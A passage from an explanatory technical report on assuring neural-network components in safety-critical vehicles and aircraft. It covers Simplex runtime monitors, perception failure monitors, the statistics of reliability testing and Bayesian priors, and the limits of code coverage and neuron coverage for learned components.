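Engineers can limit the authority of a learned component too. The usual pattern is the Simplex architecture, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, trace to the computer scientist Lui Sha, one of their co-authors. It pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can verify with a simpler one that engineers can. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The system repeats four steps many times a second:

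1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes an action, such as a speed and a steering angle.
2. A runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the system in operation, uses a model of the vehicle to predict where that action would lead.
3. A switching rule compares the prediction with the states from which the simpler controller could still keep the vehicle safe. If the prediction falls among them, the action goes ahead.
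4. If it doesn't, the simpler controller takes over.

The simpler controller doesn't have to do everything the learned one does, a point *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental. A car's backup controller might only brake, for example. Because the simpler controller can do less, engineers have a chance of verifying it completely.

Burns and Littlewood explain why such an unequal pair is easier to assess than two similar channels. If the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 percent chance that the simple one contains any fault, the assessor can multiply these figures to get at most one joint failure in a million demands. This works because a failure of the complex channel can't change whether the simple one has a fault. The assessor still has to justify the 1 percent, and a mistake in the requirements could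 defeat both channels.

The switching rule has to be calculated for each use. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle might have a backup that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, starting 0.3 seconds after the monitor triggers it. The car covers 6 metres before the brakes act and then needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch while the obstacle is still at least 46 metres away.

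If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres before the next check, so the rule must be to brake if the obstacle is closer than 48 metres. If the learned controller could be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared between checks, that threshold rises to about 49 metres. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, the car needs 88 metres instead of 48.

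The range of the sensors also limits the car's speed. If the monitor can reliably detect an obstacle only within 60 metres, the car must stay below about 81 km/h on the dry road and 59 km/h on the wet one. However, a rule written for wet roads will make the car brake unnecessarily on dry ones for obstacles that the learned controller would have steered around. If the real brakes are weaker than those in the model, the guarantee no longer holds.

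### When the learned component is the one that sees

This calculation also assumes that the monitor has the obstacle's correct position. If the monitor and the controller both get that position from the same neural network, and the network misses the obstacle, the monitor will not detect the danger. The monitor therefore needs a separate way to detect obstacles.

Perception Simplex, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, provides one for solid obstacles. It uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm that groups the points into objects. Its designers worked out how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the algorithm always to detect it. That gives a maximum safe speed, as in the braking example. But the algorithm detects only that something is there, and the car's only response is to stop.

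Many tasks don't have even this much of a substitute. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing, and say that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks. This is a serious objection to using Simplex for perception. The remaining option is to look for signs that the network can't currently be trusted.

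Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor. The first checks whether the aircraft is still within the operational design domain, using, for example, the weather, its position or the brightness of the image. The second looks for unfamiliar images, meaning those unlike the training data. The third tries to predict whether the network will fail on a particular image, using signs such as unusual internal signals or an object that vanishes between frames. Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, because a network can process an unfamiliar image correctly and still fail on an ordinary one.

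In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict when a standard object detector, YOLOv8, would miss a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and raises an alarm when the two don't match. They set it to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, so it rejected about one in twenty of the pictures in which the detector had found everyone. For each monitor they tested, they then measured the share of people the detector found in the pictures the monitor accepted.

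| Monitor | Ordinary pictures | Rain, snow or fog | Cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | – | – |
| Three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs | 65.1–65.5% | 67.3–68.3% | 13.2–14.9% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor | 84.5% | 71.4% | 19.3% |

On ordinary pictures, the standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs were hardly better than no monitor. The new monitor was much better, but the person detector still missed 15.5 percent of the people in the pictures the monitor accepted. The new monitor's advantage shrank to a few percentage points in bad weather, when a car would need it most. On sketches, two of the standard methods did better.

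At ten pictures a second, a 5 percent false alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average, so a car could not brake for each of them. It would have to wait for several alarms in a row, which uses up stopping distance. This monitor is also made of neural networks, so although it can reduce the number of missed people, it can't serve as the simple, verified monitor in Simplex.

### Letting the monitor use the network's output

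A monitor that detects only shapes will brake too often because it can't distinguish a vehicle parked in the next lane from one directly ahead. The learned component usually can, but designers have traditionally kept its information from the monitor, because sharing it could let a fault in the learned component spread to the monitor meant to catch it. Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues published in May 2026, lets the monitor use some of this information.

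In the lane detection example, the monitor still finds obstacles with lidar and the conventional algorithm, but it uses the learned component's lane markings to decide how to respond. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

Bansal and colleagues let a monitor borrow another function only if that function is independent of the one being supervised, meaning neither provides input to the other. The monitor may not use a function that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because a single fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor. They prove that a missed obstacle can't cause a collision when lane detection is correct.

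Bansal and colleagues also consider what happens if lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. For illustration, suppose that a lane fault alone leads to an accident 20 percent of the time and an unsupervised obstacle fault 50 percent of the time, and that half of all lane faults also mislead the monitor. With both faults present, the chance of an accident is 60 percent with no monitor, 20 percent with Perception Simplex and 40 percent with Synergistic Simplex. Using the lane markings in the monitor therefore reduces protection in this case. Bansal and colleagues argue that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails, since the car might drift into oncoming traffic anyway.

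In simulation, replaying commands recorded on an empty road made the learned driver ignore a stationary obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the unsupervised car crashed in all ten runs, while the two supervised designs, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, stopped every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, no car crashed, but Perception Simplex completed only one of ten runs because it stopped unnecessarily, while Synergistic Simplex completed seven.

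The design also lets the monitor send information to the learned component, so that the car can plan a route around the obstacle instead of stopping. The driving model in the first simulation could not accept this information, so Bansal and colleagues tested the feature with another planner, which finished 29 of 39 runs.

These results show that borrowing the lane markings can prevent many unnecessary stops, but they are much weaker evidence of safety in traffic. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. The simulated roads had no other traffic, and the weather was always clear.

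The definition of independence is also weaker than it sounds, because it prevents one function from supplying input to the other but allows both to draw on the same source. Here, a single driving model produced the lanes and the learned obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data, so glare could plausibly spoil both, and the proof offers no protection when that happens.

### Nowhere safe to stop, and failing together

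All these designs need a safe state, or at least an action that always keeps the system safe for a little longer. Bansal and colleagues explicitly assume this in their proof. A car on an empty road can meet this requirement by stopping, but stopping in a fast lane of a busy motorway creates a new hazard.

How an aircraft can stay safe depends on when the component fails. If a landing system loses sight of the runway early enough, the aircraft can climb away and try again, but this uses fuel, and the aircraft must eventually land. If there is a pilot, the pilot can land it. Otherwise, the backup must be able to complete the landing, which may require the same difficult perception as the component it replaces. If it does, Simplex is no longer an easy solution, because the backup controller is no longer simple.

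Engineers might then add a second network and compare the two. But Knight and Leveson's students, working separately, still wrote programs that failed on the same difficult inputs, which gives good reason to doubt that the networks would fail independently. Two networks trained on similar pictures have even more in common than the students did. If neither training set includes helicopters against dark ground, both networks may miss the same helicopter, and their agreement will make the empty display look more trustworthy than it is.

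Developers can at least measure how often two networks fail together by repeating the 1986 experiment with networks in place of students. They would run both networks on the same labelled pictures, count the aircraft that both miss, and compare that count with the number expected if the networks failed independently. This test can reveal a strong dependence, but it can't show that joint failures are as rare as one in a billion hours. A different kind of sensor offers better protection than a second network, since radar still works in glare that blinds a camera. Even then, both channels may share a mistake in the requirements, such as a list of aircraft types that leaves out gliders.

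## How much reliability can testing demonstrate?

Testing can show that a system is fairly reliable, but not that it fails less than once in a billion hours, because the test would take far too long.

### The failure-free test formula

If a system fails at random, at an average rate of r failures per hour, its chance of running for t hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵗ, where e is about 2.718. A system that averages one failure per 1,000 hours has a 37 percent chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing, so a failure-free test of that length is weak evidence that the true failure rate is lower than one per 1,000 hours. The chance drops to 5 percent for 3,000 hours, so a failure-free test of that length is good evidence of a lower rate.

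To show that the rate is below r, engineers run the test until a system exactly that bad would have only a small chance, a, of passing. Setting e⁻ʳᵗ equal to a and solving for t gives:

t = −ln(a) ÷ r

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 1 − a is the confidence. For 95 percent confidence, −ln(a) is about 3, so the test must last 3 ÷ r hours. For 99 percent, it must last 4.6 ÷ r hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multipliers for software that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, but counts demands instead of hours.

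| Target failure rate | Failure-free test for 95% confidence | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 hours | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

Identical units can split the test hours, so ten of them would finish the 10⁻⁴ test in about four months. But the hypothetical fleet from Section 1 logs only 90 million hours in 30 years. If the failure never occurred in that time, engineers could claim a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is still some 30 times higher than the 10⁻⁹ target, and the aircraft would be due for retirement. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement for 10⁻⁹ from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

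### What the formula assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because assessors kept meeting developers who wanted to calculate reliability by putting their operating hours into the formula. In one of their examples, a client offers logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. Those hours count as evidence only if the new use will supply the same mix of inputs as the old one, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone would show that for anything as complicated as an operating system.

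Software with a reliable record can fail when its inputs differ only slightly from those in the record. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops performing its safety function, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. Logs of normal use won't contain that combination. If a new installation occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though every other input matches the record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but the program soon stopped working properly when they switched on a jammer.

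The system and its failure rate must also stay the same throughout the test, and failures must be independent of one another. Pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a million pictures from one flight amount to far fewer than a million independent tests. The simple formula does not account for this correlation, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the statistics to correlated outcomes.

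Finally, testers who notice only half of the failures need twice as many hours without an observed failure to support the same claim. Failures of a learned perception component can be hard to notice, because testers can tell that the traffic detector missed a glider only if they have some other record that the glider was there. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a similar difficulty with a monitor that can override a self-driving car. When the monitor brakes and no accident follows, engineers have to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done to learn whether the braking was necessary. Many logs also record failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic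 conclusions.

### Why debugging doesn't shorten the test

When a program fails during development, programmers fix it. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to the lengthening gaps between these failures and extrapolates to estimate how reliable the latest version is, without a long test of that version.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) extrapolates from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli then considered a flight-control program that runs ten times a second and must have at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight, which allows fewer than three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued perfectly, programmers would reach that level by removing 23 bugs, but the last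 of those bugs would take an average of 340,000 years of testing to appear.

Testing faster than real time makes the wait for a failure manageable only when a system acts very rarely and each test is quick. For a system that receives one input a minute and is tested at 1,000 times real speed, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last bug would take 19 to 66 years, depending on which of the six programs was tested. With one decision a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. Flight controls and cameras are at the other extreme because they process inputs very frequently.

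Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing yields diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so programmers fix those first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure once 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times that estimate once 130 had occurred. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

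Reliability growth models also usually assume that fixes work. A bad fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time without failure.

They looked for other evidence that could fill the gap. Suppose that a development method has produced an adequate system in ten projects out of ten. For someone who started with no opinion about the method, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of failing. The track record is useful evidence, but one in twelve is far from one in a billion. Mathematical proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their view not enough.

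One response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which a safety assessment could never assume that software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate protection had to provide any further reliability the system needed. Civil aviation instead relies on development assurance, which they consider insufficient evidence for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

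In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judge that the basic message of their earlier work still holds, although cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. With enough simulated hours, the main doubt shifts from the length of the test to whether the simulator behaves like the real surroundings and whether the program that judges the results is correct. They also argue that the limit on what can be demonstrated depends on the system and on how much testing its maker can afford, and reject the common reading of their work that nobody can ever demonstrate better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Meanwhile, reliability requirements had become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that failed at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

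### The mileage problem for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven by humans in the United States in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

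Real cars won't have a perfect record, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far they would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20 percent. If the cars' death rate matched that of human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. About 96 people would die during the driving, which would be unacceptable in a test programme. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to support a claim about them.

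The fleet of 100 now looks small. In the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list calculated that 100,000 cars driving for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Section 9 reports what real fleets have driven. A larger fleet overcomes the objection about time, but the original question was how to show that cars are safe before the public uses them. The software would also change during those 14 years.

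### Adding what engineers already believe

The formula leaves out what engineers usually know about a system before the test, perhaps from verifying a simple backup controller or running millions of simulated miles. Bayesian statistics lets them include this knowledge. They first state how probable they think each failure rate is, which is called a prior, and then update it with the test results. This gives them a probability that the system is good enough. Classical 95 percent confidence instead means that a system exactly at the limit would have failed the test 95 percent of the time.

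A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence detailed enough to justify one. If assessors choose a convenient curve, its shape can introduce assumptions they can't defend. When a test produces few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring much less from the assessor. An early version, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), starts from a single expert claim, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is below this goal." Many priors fit that claim, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer.

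Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. In their example, a developer aims to make a car 100 times safer than a human driver and is 90 percent confident of having succeeded. The assessor wants 95 percent confidence in a weaker claim, that the car is at least as safe as a human. The worst case consistent with the developer's confidence is a 90 percent chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10 percent chance that it is only just worse than a human.

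The odds in favour of a good car start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so testing must multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, because a bad car is more likely to have killed someone. The two death rates differ by 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, so the car must drive ln(2.1) ÷ (1.08 × 10⁻⁸), or about 69 million miles, without a death. This distance depends heavily on the starting confidence. The first and third rows below are Zhao and colleagues' results, and the others follow from the same calculation.

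| Confidence before the test that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts out 50 percent confident that the system is reliable enough gets almost the same answer as Kalra and Paddock, while one who starts out 95 percent confident needs no road test because the prior alone provides the required confidence. Reviewers of such a calculation should therefore spend most of their time on the evidence for the prior.

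Good prior evidence is easiest to find for simple parts. In *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao (2016) considers it possible that software will never fail in its particular environment if it is simple enough. A basic braking monitor might qualify, but a network that recognises pedestrians can't, because its developers already know it gets some pictures wrong.

The method also becomes very demanding once failures occur. To support a claim that cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires 5 billion miles and Zhao and colleagues' requires 79 billion. The worst case is now that a car meeting the developer's goal would be so safe that 43 deaths would be very unlikely. In that case, the deaths count heavily against the belief that this car meets the goal.

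Even a strong prior doesn't make it practical to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing. With 90 percent prior confidence that the true rate is 10⁻¹¹ or lower, the same calculation still requires 755 million failure-free hours, or 86,000 years on one unit. Engineers who can test for only 10,000 hours would have to be almost 95 percent sure that the rate is that low before they start.

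### When the system changes

All these totals assume that the system does not change during the test. On the strictest view, any change to the software resets the count to zero, because even a short edit can introduce a serious fault. Suppose the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, flying 3 million hours a year, gets new software every three months. Each version accumulates 750,000 hours, which supports a claimed failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at best, however many years the fleet flies.

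Discarding all the earlier evidence after a small change seems wasteful. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. In their example, version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. Engineers then replace it with version B, which they believe is no worse.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles that B needs |
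|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor has a 1 percent doubt that B is at least as good as A, B needs more than a quarter of the miles in the original test. With a 20 percent doubt, B needs more miles than A did, despite A's good record. This is because the assessor had direct evidence that A met its goal, but for B has only the comparison with A. An assessor with the same direct evidence about B would do better to assess it from scratch. Past a certain point, extra miles by A even weaken the case for B, because they make A look so good that the remaining doubt is mostly about whether B is worse than A.

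A move to new surroundings has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises assessors for either keeping or discarding all the old evidence. In its example, a car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer, when difficult conditions make up 9 percent of situations instead of 14 percent. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. On these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The saving is modest, and it comes from moving to easier conditions. Summer evidence would be a much weaker guide to winter. The example also assumes that the car's software stays the same, and the paper lists software updates as future work.

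Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme called confidence bootstrapping, which keeps the early risk small while developers collect new evidence. A developer starts with a small deployment, predicts how long it can run without failure, and expands it as safe operation strengthens the prediction. People must still accept some risk before the evidence is complete.

### Certifying one in a billion by sampling

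A test on stored pictures is much faster than a flight or a drive, and the tester can repeat it after every update. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using this speed to certify neural networks against a limit on failure probability. A public authority first sets the limit and the range of disturbances the network must withstand, such as glare or scratches on a lens. A tester takes pictures that the network classifies correctly, disturbs each one at random many times, and estimates how often the network would then misclassify it. The tester averages these estimates and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general theorem about averages. The network passes if the total is below the limit.

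Levy and Perl give the example of a failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁹ with 99 percent confidence and say that the developer can calculate the required sample size in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by more than a margin m is at most e^(−2nm²), where n is the number of samples. Even with no measured failures, m can't be larger than 10⁻⁹, so n must be at least 4.6 ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. The failure-free formula requires only 4.6 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or 4.6 billion pictures.

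| Limit, at 99% confidence with no failures | Failure-free formula | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per picture | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 10⁻⁹ per picture | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour, at ten pictures a second | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |

At a million pictures a second, testing the 4.6 billion pictures required by the failure-free formula would take 77 minutes, while testing the 2.3 × 10¹⁸ required by Hoeffding's inequality would take about 73,000 years. The gap is this large because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any average of values between 0 and 1, including results as variable as coin tosses. Results that are almost always "no failure" vary far less, which is why the failure-free formula can require fewer pictures. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are conservative, but at 10⁻⁹ they are too conservative to use.

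The last row matters because the worked example, an automatic braking system, limits failures per hour of operation, while the test measures failures per picture. If a single wrong picture counted as a failure, the limit per picture would be 36,000 times stricter than the hourly limit. Braking systems usually combine several pictures, which relaxes the requirement, but then the tester has to sample whole sequences.

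The estimate for each picture has its own weakness because it is an extrapolation, like a reliability-growth model's. The tool, called RoMA, doesn't need to observe failures. It fits a bell curve to the network's confidence in its best wrong answer and uses the curve's tail to calculate how often the network would choose that answer. In one check on a language model, where the bell curve did not fit well, RoMA's estimate was 0.17 percentage points from the true value of about 94.6 percent. That is good for most purposes, but the error is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹.

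The procedure also leaves out the network's ordinary mistakes, because the tester starts from pictures that the network gets right. A network that misses one pedestrian in 100 in clear, undisturbed pictures could still pass if disturbances rarely changed its correct answers. The certificate would be useful evidence of robustness, but it would not show a limit on how often the car fails to detect someone.

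Neither bound covers distribution shift, and Levy and Perl state that a material change in the surroundings invalidates the certificate. Even a small gap in the test pictures can invalidate it. Suppose that the test set contains no snow, that a car spends one of every 1,000 driving hours in snow, and that the network fails once per 1,000 hours of snow. Snow then adds a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the limit, and no number of snow-free pictures would reveal it. To support 10⁻⁹ by sampling alone, the developer would have to show that conditions missing from the test make up less than about a billionth of the car's driving time.

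## Why do the usual software checks say less about a learned component?

Testing cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates, so engineers who build conventional software also check the program itself. They write complete requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, review the code, and measure how much of it the tests exercised. These checks work because the code specifies the program's behaviour. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training, called weights. The code that uses them is short and consists of arithmetic that could be the same for a pedestrian detector and a tumour detector.

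### Requirements, tracing and review

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) compares machine learning with the car industry's functional safety standard, which calls for engineers to refine each requirement until they can verify the code against it. "Identify pedestrians" works as a top-level requirement, and engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. It is hard to refine further because people seem to learn categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples, so Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a complete rule. Engineers can write partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, and use them to filter out some false detections.

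As Section 1 explained, the training pictures have to supply the missing detail, but no set of pictures is complete. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes replacing the complete specification with a partial description of the behaviour, as strong as engineers can make it, and a set of requirements for the data. Reviewers could then check, for instance, that the pictures include children, wheelchair users and rain at night. They could still overlook a combination that nobody listed, such as a wheelchair user in the rain at night.

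Tracing also fails for a learned component. In the traffic detector's ordinary software, an engineer can point to the line that blocks warnings below 300 feet and question any line that serves no requirement. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to match a network's weights to particular functions. An engineer therefore can't identify the weights that detect children or rule out weights that do something unwanted.

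Code review also reveals little about a learned component. A reviewer can confirm in a few minutes that the code multiplies and adds correctly, but this doesn't show how the network will handle pedestrians. Salay and colleagues went through the 34 techniques that the car standard lists for single software units and found that about 40 percent, such as the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, do not apply to a learned component at all. Other techniques still work, including testing at boundary values and injecting faults, which for a network can mean breaking connections or changing weights at random.

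Dmitriev and colleagues suggest a way to fit a network into the existing aviation rules. They treat the trained network as the detailed requirements, and programmers then show that the code implements it faithfully. This is a reasonable reading of the rules, but it works only because level D, the lowest level with any safety effect, does not require checks on detailed requirements. A developer can therefore meet every applicable objective without showing that the network itself is right.

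The rules do require answers to those questions at level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a network intended for that level and reports that the tracing problem makes it practically infeasible to identify detailed requirements that go beyond the higher-level ones. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) assesses the mismatch between aviation standards and machine learning, and a joint industry committee is writing a new standard to fill the gaps (see Section 8).

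### Full code coverage from one test

A toy pedestrian detector shows why structural coverage reveals so little. Its inputs are the height and width of a shape in metres. It has two neurons, the small calculating units that make up a network, and each replaces a negative result with zero:

- A = height − width, which is large for tall, narrow shapes.
- B = height − 2, which is above zero only for shapes taller than 2 metres.
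- Score = A − 2B. The car treats any score above 0.5 as a pedestrian.

| Shape | Height | Width | A | B | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | Pedestrian |
| Lamp post | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 | Not a pedestrian |
| Wheelchair user, from the side | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Not a pedestrian |

The network's program calculates each neuron's sum in a loop, sets the sum to zero if it is negative, and then calculates the score. Testing it with the adult runs every line. A's sum is positive and B's is negative, so the program's only true-or-false condition takes both values. This single test achieves full statement coverage and full MC/DC, the strict measure described in Section 2, yet the detector misses the wheelchair user. If training had produced "A − 50B" instead, the code and its coverage would be the same.

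Real networks behave similarly. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an earlier finding that one randomly chosen input achieved 100 percent code coverage. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so the conventional measures cannot distinguish a thorough set of tests from a poor one.

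### Counting neurons instead of lines

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. In the toy detector, the adult activates only neuron A, so coverage is 50 percent. Adding a test with the lamp post raises coverage to 100 percent, but the detector still misses the wheelchair user.

*DeepXplore* presents neuron coverage as a much better measure of thoroughness than code coverage. A standard test set of 10,000 pictures activated between 57.7 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks, leaving room for improvement. However, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly 100 percent neuron coverage, and notes that tests can miss unusual behaviour even at full coverage.

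Researchers then devised finer measures. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count the sections that tests reach. Others measure how far the network's internal signals during a test are from those produced by the training data. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several such measures with the faults that tests found, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection.

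*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines Neural Coverage, a leading measure from 2023 based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. If a neuron outputs +10 in one test and −10 in another, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so a larger set of tests gets a lower score. The measure's designers responded by counting only tests that raise the score. But then the score depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and 100 if the larger ones do. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42 percent. The measure also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to judge when they have tested enough.

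Kim and colleagues also object to judging a coverage measure by how many faults the tests find, since a test set of only extreme cases might find many faults while covering little. This is a fair defence of coverage in general, but a gap in neuron coverage is less useful than a gap in code coverage. A gap in code coverage points to a missing test or unneeded code, whereas nobody knows which requirement an inactive neuron serves or whether it matters.

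### Five meanings of "non-deterministic"

Engineers often object that learned components are non-deterministic, but they use the word for several different problems. They can remove most of these.

| Source of variation | What happens | Can engineers remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random training | The same data produce a different network | Yes, for the finished product, by keeping one trained network |
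| Change of hardware | Rounding differs slightly | Largely, by fixing the hardware and software and testing on them |
| Sampled outputs | The program picks its answer at random from several candidates | Yes, by always choosing the most probable answer |
| Learning in operation | The network changes after approval | Yes, by freezing it |
| Sensitivity to tiny input changes | Two almost identical pictures get different answers | Only in part, by training for it |

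Training usually begins with random weights, and Salay and colleagues note that the same data can produce networks with very different internal structures, even if they behave similarly. Developers who retrain a network may therefore be unable to reuse evidence about the old one's internal workings, though the random starting weights do not make a finished network erratic.

Rounding differences arise because computers store numbers with limited precision. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Two processors that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore produce results that differ in the last digits, which matters when a score is very close to the threshold. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants developers to document every change they make when moving a network to the aircraft's computer and to show that none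 degrades the network's behaviour.

Chatbots usually sample their outputs, picking each word at random according to its probability, but a pedestrian detector doesn't need to. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA distinguishes "learned" systems from "learning" ones, which keep learning in operation. It will start by approving only systems that have stopped learning.

Even a frozen network on fixed hardware can still be sensitive to tiny input changes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined a network that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft, and calculated whether small input changes could alter its advice in five chosen situations. In two of them, changing each input by at most 0.05, on the scale used in the paper, could alter the advice, while in the other three, changes of up to 0.1 could not.

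A frozen network can thus be completely repeatable and still surprise its designers. Repeatability helps investigators reproduce a failure after an accident, but designers can't work out the network's output by inspecting its weights, so they have to run it. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that such outputs are not unpredictable, because a model responds consistently to similar inputs. It usually does, but a safety case has to cover the exceptions, such as those Katz and colleagues found in a very small network.

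### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tested. A suitable property for the toy detector, based on the 9-foot rule, is that no shape between 2.7 and 5 metres tall and up to 3 metres wide should count as a pedestrian. A program called a solver searches that range for a shape that scores above 0.5, and the property holds if none exists.

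The toy detector fails for a post 2.7 metres tall and 0.2 metres wide, where A is 2.5, B is 0.7 and the score is 1.1. If developers retrain the network and the score becomes A − 5B, a solver can then prove the property in either of two ways.

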